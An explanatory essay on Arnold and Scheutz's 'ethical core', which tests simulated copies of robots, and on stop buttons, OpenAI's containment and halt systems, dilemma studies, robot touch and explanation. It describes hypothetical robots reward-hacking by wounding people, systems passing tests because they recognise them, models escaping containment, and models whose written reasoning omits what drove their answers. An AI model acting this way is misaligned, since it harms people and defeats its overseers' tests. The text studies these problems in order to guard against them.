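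One of Arnold and Scheutz's examples is a rescue robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake and aims to report as many wounded people as possible. It learns on the job and discovers that wounding a healthy person gives it one more to report. They say that existing planning programs could arrive at this strategy.

At a random moment, the core adjusts a simulation until it matches what the robot is sensing. It saves a snapshot of the AI, starts a copy from it and connects the copy to the simulation. While the original goes on searching the rubble, the copy might come across a healthy person with nobody else around to report. A scenario generator, which Arnold and Scheutz liken to programs that write stories, has created both the scene and the right response, which here is to leave the person unharmed. If the copy does so, the core deletes it and waits until the next test. If the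 copy attacks, the core stops the original too. A simple shutdown program first takes over the body, as a pilot takes over from an autopilot, and brings it to a state where the power can safely be cut.

Testing a copy has advantages over testing the robot itself. The original stays available if somebody needs it during the test. Nobody has to fit it back into a world that changed during the test, or erase its memory of the test. If the copy fails, the original also can't learn which action led to the shutdown, because it never took that action.

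Their other example is a program that protects a web server and teaches itself to recognise new attacks. It has started to let through some data packets that an intruder could use to reach sensitive information. The core runs many simulated attacks against the copy and finds that the copy admits packets it should refuse.

In both cases the core could find the fault before it harms anybody, which is an advantage over a button. But both cases are easy because nobody disputes that a rescue robot should not injure people. The generator would also have to produce a scene with a healthy bystander before anyone knew that healthy bystanders were in danger. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge this limit for the firewall, saying that detection depends on how sophisticated the generator is.

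When the ethical core finds a fault, it shuts the system down as a person with a stop button would, only earlier, and this may still be too late. If tests are a day apart and the robot learns harmful behavior an hour after one, it could hurt people for most of a day before the next. More frequent tests would shorten that time, but matching the simulation to a collapsed building may be slow, and Arnold and Scheutz accept that this could limit when tests can take place.

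### Hard scenarios and dishonest systems

Arnold and Scheutz think even a clever system is very unlikely to work out what its testers want and supply it, because of a "computational asymmetry". They argue that a program can easily use a set of ethical rules to generate a difficult situation along with its solution, and can easily check an answer, but that finding the solution from the situation alone is hard. Similarly, multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but recovering them from the product can take an ordinary computer an impractically long time. They say the asymmetry holds "regardless of the intelligence level of the system".

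They support this not with a proof but with a comparison to cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules and can produce very complicated patterns. They argue that because a program can list these patterns one after another, the patterns are undecidable, meaning that no program can always tell whether a given pattern is among them. That inference is invalid, because a program can also list the even numbers, and telling whether a number is even is trivial. Some automata do raise undecidable questions, but that doesn't show that moral situations are hard in the same way.

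Even if the claim were true, it would not help the core tell a dishonest robot from a well-meaning one. If two duties in a scene conflict so subtly that finding the right action takes an enormous amount of computing, a well-meaning robot will fail for the same reason as a bad one. If the scene is easy enough for the well-meaning robot to solve, a dishonest robot of equal ability can solve it too, and can give the right answer for as long as it thinks somebody is watching. Making the scenes harder therefore tests a robot's ability rather than its intentions. The core can expose a dishonest robot only if the robot mistakes the simulation for the real world.

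### How many failures should stop a robot?

Even if the disguise is perfect, the core still has to decide how much failure to tolerate, which is difficult. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty robot fails 5% of the scenarios and a sound robot fails 1% by mistake, perhaps because a scene was confusing or the generator's answer was wrong. If the tests are independent, the faulty robot has about a 5% chance of passing 60 in a row (0.95^60), which may be acceptable, but the sound robot has about a 45% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.99^60).

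| Rule for stopping the robot | Faulty robot escapes | Sound robot gets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First failure in 60 tests | 5% | 45% |
| Second failure in 60 tests | 19% | 12% |
| Fifth failure in 200 tests | 3% | 5% |

Arnold and Scheutz describe a core that shuts the system down after a single failed test. With these figures, it would stop nearly half of all sound rescue robots within 60 tests, possibly with people still under the rubble. Running more tests with a more lenient rule lowers both error rates, but the last rule in the table lets a robot carry on after its copy has attacked four simulated people. A sensible designer would probably treat an attack differently from a breach of manners, and have a person examine the saved copy before deciding what to do about lesser failures. That person would need to understand what went wrong, which is difficult when the system is a black box.

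The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because all the scenarios come from one generator. If it never produces the kind of situation that triggers the fault, 200 tests are no better than 60.

Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge much of this. They say that passing a test does not guarantee that a system is ethical, and that verification would be better. Success in a test scenario is weak evidence of success in the real situation unless the two are closely alike and equally difficult ethically. They cannot yet say how the core should judge a system that helps another do wrong or merely lets it happen. Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a short simulation. For instance, a way of distributing supplies may look fair on a small scale but lead to severe shortages over the years.

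Arnold and Scheutz also make no recommendation about who should run the core. Somebody has to choose the ethical perspectives behind the scenarios, write the rules from which the generator derives its answers, and decide what happens after a failure. These choices require the explicit norms that Arnold and Scheutz had wanted inside the robot. The core moves those norms to the tester without settling what they should be. A company that refused to take a dangerous car off the road could presumably also set its own core to use easy scenarios.

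### Stop buttons and tests in 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, so on paper the article covers noticing a problem as well as stopping the system. The article does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems that year, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

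OpenAI has built something close to a big red button for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system breaks down. Like the ethical core's shutdown program, the system works from outside the model, so it does not rely on the model complying. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring program has decided that there is a problem, so a firewall that has been letting intruders in for a month will already have done a month's damage by the time it is stopped.

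The company has other precautions besides the halt system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from later the same month, sets out precautions for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

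This partly meets Arnold and Scheutz's request, since OpenAI looks for problems in advance and keeps looking. However, the containment tests show whether a model could escape, not how it would treat a patient or a customer if it stayed contained. Arnold and Scheutz wrote that "our responsibility can never stop at just ensuring AI does not break free". The reviews come closer to their concern, but a review before deployment cannot catch what a system learns afterwards, so OpenAI relies on monitoring for that.

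In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Like verification, a safety case sets out the grounds for trust before anything goes wrong, but it can still rest largely on test results.

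Such test results are less reliable if the system can tell it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Arnold and Scheutz saw that this would be a problem for the core. If a copy recognises the simulation and passes for that reason, the original keeps running, and it can probably recognise the next test too.

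A robot's suspicion that it is being tested spoils the results when that suspicion is accurate. A robot that suspected a test everywhere, even on a real hospital ward, would have the same reason to behave well everywhere. But if it suspects only the real tests, the 5% failure rate in the invented example falls towards zero during testing, and the faulty robot passes 200 tests as easily as 60. A failure would still be informative, because a robot that attacks a simulated bystander does so despite any suspicion it had.

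## Robots among people: dilemmas, touch and explanation

The tests in the 2018 paper check for obvious wrongs, such as a rescue robot injuring a bystander. Much of Arnold's other work concerns ordinary situations where the wrong is harder to identify, because a robot shares a room with people who want different things from it. He has also studied the extreme case of a forced choice between deaths.

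### Dilemmas and what they leave out

In 2015 Arnold, Scheutz, the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues published the first comparison of people's moral judgements about a human and a robot in the same dilemma. In two online experiments, 316 people read about a runaway train in a mine. If nobody acts, four miners die. Diverting the train saves them but kills another miner. Some participants read about a repairman at the switch, and others about a repair robot.

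Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice one miner to save the four, and blamed it more than the man if it did nothing. They generally thought the man was also allowed to divert the train, but blamed him more for diverting it than for leaving the switch alone. Malle and Scheutz found the same asymmetry in three later studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. When they added drawings of the robot, the asymmetry appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one.

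The setting also matters. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a dilemma about a lethal military strike and found that people applied the same norms to artificial agents as to humans, but assigned them different amounts of blame.

Such studies are useful because the experimenters can change the agent and keep everything else the same. Designers can also learn from them that a robot that freezes in an emergency may still be blamed. But the studies measure what people expect, and killing one miner is not right just because most people expect a robot to do it. The participants also know exactly what each choice will cause, and nobody in the story can ask a question or object.

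In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz want researchers to study three things that moral dilemmas mostly leave out. One is bodily presence. In their example, a robot and a child are playing a clapping game in the family living room when the child makes a mistake and pushes the robot. A parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and beckons the child to its warm lap. It also plays its maker's jingle when somebody touches it and looks happy. The robot has intervened in a quarrel between parent and child, and its maker is using moments of affection to advertise, though none of this is a catastrophe.

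Robots can also affect how groups make decisions. A robot might join National Guard members and volunteers who are searching a flooded neighbourhood, perhaps for weeks, and sometimes have information that contradicts theirs about where to go first. If it speaks up and is usually right, the team may start deferring to it, although nobody has given it authority. Arnold and Scheutz distinguish the best decision on one occasion from the best way for the team to keep making decisions. To study the difference, they suggest giving groups long puzzles, like those in an escape room, and observing how the people treat one another as well as the robot.

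They also want more work on competing interests, which they illustrate with a robot in the common area of a senior centre. It fetches books and blankets, enforces the centre's rules and reports obvious signs of physical distress or erratic behaviour to the staff. One resident has begun to confide in it and relies on it to remember these conversations. The staff have noticed that the resident's mood is better. Lately the resident has also been bringing in sugary food, which the family and medical providers had asked the centre to keep from the resident. Other residents have noticed, and want more time with the robot themselves. One evening the resident asks it to stay past closing time to discuss a "private" matter about their health and treatment, because only the robot will listen.

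Suppose the robot promises to keep the secret and the resident says that they have stopped taking their insulin. The robot must then either break its promise or conceal a danger. If it makes no promise, listens and reports everything, the staff learn about the insulin, but the resident may never confide in it again. If it refuses to talk, the staff may not hear about the insulin. The robot could also explain beforehand what it would have to report. Arnold and Scheutz lean towards this option, saying that it may be better to disappoint the resident than to avoid a necessary conflict for the sake of an imagined bond.

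Even with that answer, the robot still needs to know whether a few biscuits count as a danger, and whether the staff can read its memory of earlier conversations. The resident's interests also conflict, since somebody who wants privacy tonight may also want to be closer to their family. Arnold and Scheutz think "negotiation" describes the task better than "solution", because perhaps no single interest will be fully met. Unlike the repairman at the switch, the robot can ask what the resident is afraid of, or offer to help them talk to a nurse, and the reply may change what it should do next.

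Some answers are still plainly wrong, such as promising secrecy while sending a transcript to the staff. The centre could have avoided some of the difficulty by telling residents, on the robot's first day, what it records and who sees the recordings. Arnold and Scheutz say that the people who design and deploy the robot have as much of a duty to be honest about such limits as those who use it. Their paper offers scenarios and research proposals rather than results, and they acknowledge that it would be unethical to experiment on the vulnerable people such robots are meant to help.

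### Touch

Touch helps people and other primates form attachments. People might also become attached to a robot they hold or stroke, whatever its designer intended. Arnold and Scheutz (2017) argue in *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics* that designers should take this into account. Engineers like soft robot bodies because these adapt to their surroundings and are safer to bump into. But a body that people want to touch can mislead them about what the robot feels for them, or give its maker a way to manipulate them.

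Arnold and Scheutz ask designers to weigh the benefits of touch against the risk of emotional manipulation, and to model intimacy on a bond with a tool rather than with a person. A violinist, for example, may love an instrument without supposing that it misses her. They also want soft robots to steer people away from destructive behaviour that the robots' bodies might encourage. Arnold told AI and Faith that softness might invite aggression or make a robot seem deceptively cute.

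His surveys with Scheutz on sex robots led him to a broader concern with intimacy. In the same interview, he said this seemed more important to study than sex itself, and described it as all the ways robots and people might share "vulnerable physical space". This includes a robot bathing somebody or helping them up after a fall.

Attachment to robots can also help people. According to *The persuasive power of robot touch* (2021), earlier studies found that touching Paro, a furry robotic seal, lowered stress, depression and pain. A hard plastic robot dog reduced loneliness in elderly people as much as a living dog did, so a robot apparently doesn't need to be soft for people to bond with it. Paro might comfort people less if it felt more like a tool. The case for restraint is therefore stronger when a company profits from the attachment, or when the attachment replaces human contact, than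 when a patient simply feels better.

Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, tested how a touch changes people's opinion of a robot. They recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 332 who finished and could correctly say whether the robot had touched anyone. Each participant watched one of eight short videos, in which a large two-armed robot directs a person to a computer and the screen goes black. The robot says either "That's OK, I know how to fix this" or "What did you do?", and in half the videos it also gently touches the person's back. It then explains how to restore the screen. The person is a man in four videos and a woman in the other four.

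Participants then rated the robot on twelve statements, from 1 to 5. They gave it better ratings for moral qualities when it had touched the person. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Participants even agreed more that the robot had "a strong sense of justice", although a hand on the back is no evidence of that. This result is the best support in the experiment for the worry about misleading people.

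Judgements of the robot's skill depended on whom it touched:

| Person in the video | Confidence in the robot's skills, with touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 3.92 | 3.28 |
| Woman | 3.69 | 3.79 |

Participants also thought the robot was fairer when it touched the person it was reprimanding, mainly when that person was the man. They rated its fairness at 3.65 when it scolded and touched him, and 2.66 when it only scolded him. For the woman, the ratings were 3.17 and 2.87. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that participants may have heard the robot's voice as male and thought it less appropriate for the robot to touch a woman at work. They did not vary the voice, so this explanation is untested. The finer comparisons between male and female participants are also unreliable, because only 12 women saw some of the videos.

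The researchers chose video partly because touching people in a laboratory raises problems of consent, and a touch is no longer spontaneous if the experimenter warns participants about it. They relied on earlier research suggesting that observers interpret a touch much as the people involved do. But an observer cannot feel how hard the hand presses or be startled by it, and an observer's approval cannot replace the consent of the person being touched.

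Experiments with real contact fill part of this gap. Chen, King and Thomaz, in *An investigation of responses to robot-initiated touch in a nursing context*, had a robotic nurse touch and wipe the forearms of 56 people, who on average responded favourably to the first touch. They liked the touch better when they believed the robot was cleaning their arm than when they believed it was comforting them, although its movements were the same. Block and Kuchenbecker (2018) found that people preferred soft, warm robot hugs to hard, cold ones, and wanted the robot to let go as soon as they were ready.

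A robot's lack of feeling may sometimes be an advantage. In *Simulating the psychological and neural effects of affective touch with soft robotics* (2024), two participants who disliked human touch found a robot's touch more acceptable. Similarly, Arnold told AI and Faith that patients with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face, might feel less pressure with a robot that does not try to read facial expressions.

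### Explanations that arrive in time

The patients in the nursing experiment responded to what they thought the robot was doing, so it matters whether a robot can truthfully tell people what it is doing. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, discuss a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a distressed bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police, but the buttons didn't do that, and the robot moved on. A single sentence from the robot at that moment could have sent the bystander to a telephone, while a full audit of its software a week later would have been too late to help.

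Arnold and colleagues think people may need to know what caused a robot's action, what the robot was trying to achieve and which norms it was following. If a robot drops a cup, its grip may have failed, or it may have wrongly believed somebody told it to let go. A robot that sits still with a nearly empty battery may seem broken when it is avoiding a child in front of the charger. The explanation also has to suit the listener and the time available. People in a hospital corridor may need to hear only that a delivery is for the fourth floor.

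Above all, the reasons a robot gives must be the ones that guided its actions. Much research on "explainable AI" builds an approximate account of an opaque system after it has acted. Arnold and colleagues consider this inadequate for robots among people. They call it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to say it was "just trying to help" when nothing in its design represents helping.

Their main example is a simulated robot in a shop that sells one pair of glasses and one watch. The robot has enough money for only one of them. One of its two rules is to leave with as many objects as possible. The other, more important rule is not to shoplift, which the researchers write as G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore). This means that the robot must never be holding any object x that it has not bought once it has left the store.

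The robot compares plans by the number of times each breaks the more important rule. It considers the other rule only to break ties:

| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |

It buys the glasses and leaves. Somebody then asks why it did not leave with everything. The program first checks whether the question's premise is true. If the person had asked why it bought nothing, it would have replied that it did buy something. It then checks whether the alternative was possible. It could have left with both objects, although it could not have bought both. So it searches for the plan that does this while breaking its rules as little as possible, and finds the last one in the table. It answers that it could have left with everything, but would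 have broken more important rules.

If the person asks for more detail, the robot says that it would have picked up both objects, bought the watch and left, and that leaving with glasses it had not paid for is worse than leaving without the watch. The person can also ask it to suppose that it did not have to bring everything. The robot replies that it would then simply have left the store, and the person can make the change permanent by saying "make it so".

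These answers come from the same rules that produced the plan. They are short, and the listener decides how much more to hear. Asked why it chose the glasses over the watch, the robot would honestly answer that the two plans were equally good and the choice was arbitrary. A system that makes up its reasons afterwards could easily invent a preference.

The example is very simple, as Arnold and colleagues acknowledge. The robot knows everything about the shop, its actions always work, and it understands questions only in certain forms. It does not estimate what the listener already knows, and it explains itself only when asked, so it would not have helped the bystander on the boardwalk. In a real shop, it would also have to know whose permission counts, since it deletes a rule when told "you may".

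Language models have the opposite strengths. They can answer almost any question in fluent prose, but their stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer be typical, but the experiment shows that a plausible chain of reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

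Some robots now run on models of this kind. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it acts. Bystanders could find this text useful if it really guides the robot's movement. Engineers can test that by altering a step in the written reasoning and checking whether the robot changes what it does. The shop robot needs no such test, but it would not be able to operate in a real supermarket.

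### How far the field has followed

In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed research on social robots in care, education and the home. They found 43 relevant papers from 2006 to 2023, 24 of them on healthcare, and the number of papers rose over time. Like Arnold and Scheutz, these papers discuss attachment, manipulation, consent and whether robots replace human company. But Abbo and colleagues still consider the values that arise during interaction, rather than those people bring to it, "underexplored". Their review also leaves out service and transport robots, so it contains little about machines like the one on the boardwalk.

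With the help of two groups of ethics experts, they turned the results into the HRI Value Compass, a web tool that helps researchers identify the values at stake in a design. A designer planning the senior centre's robot could use it to notice that privacy, welfare and autonomy all matter there, but would still have to decide what the robot should say when the resident asks it to keep a secret.
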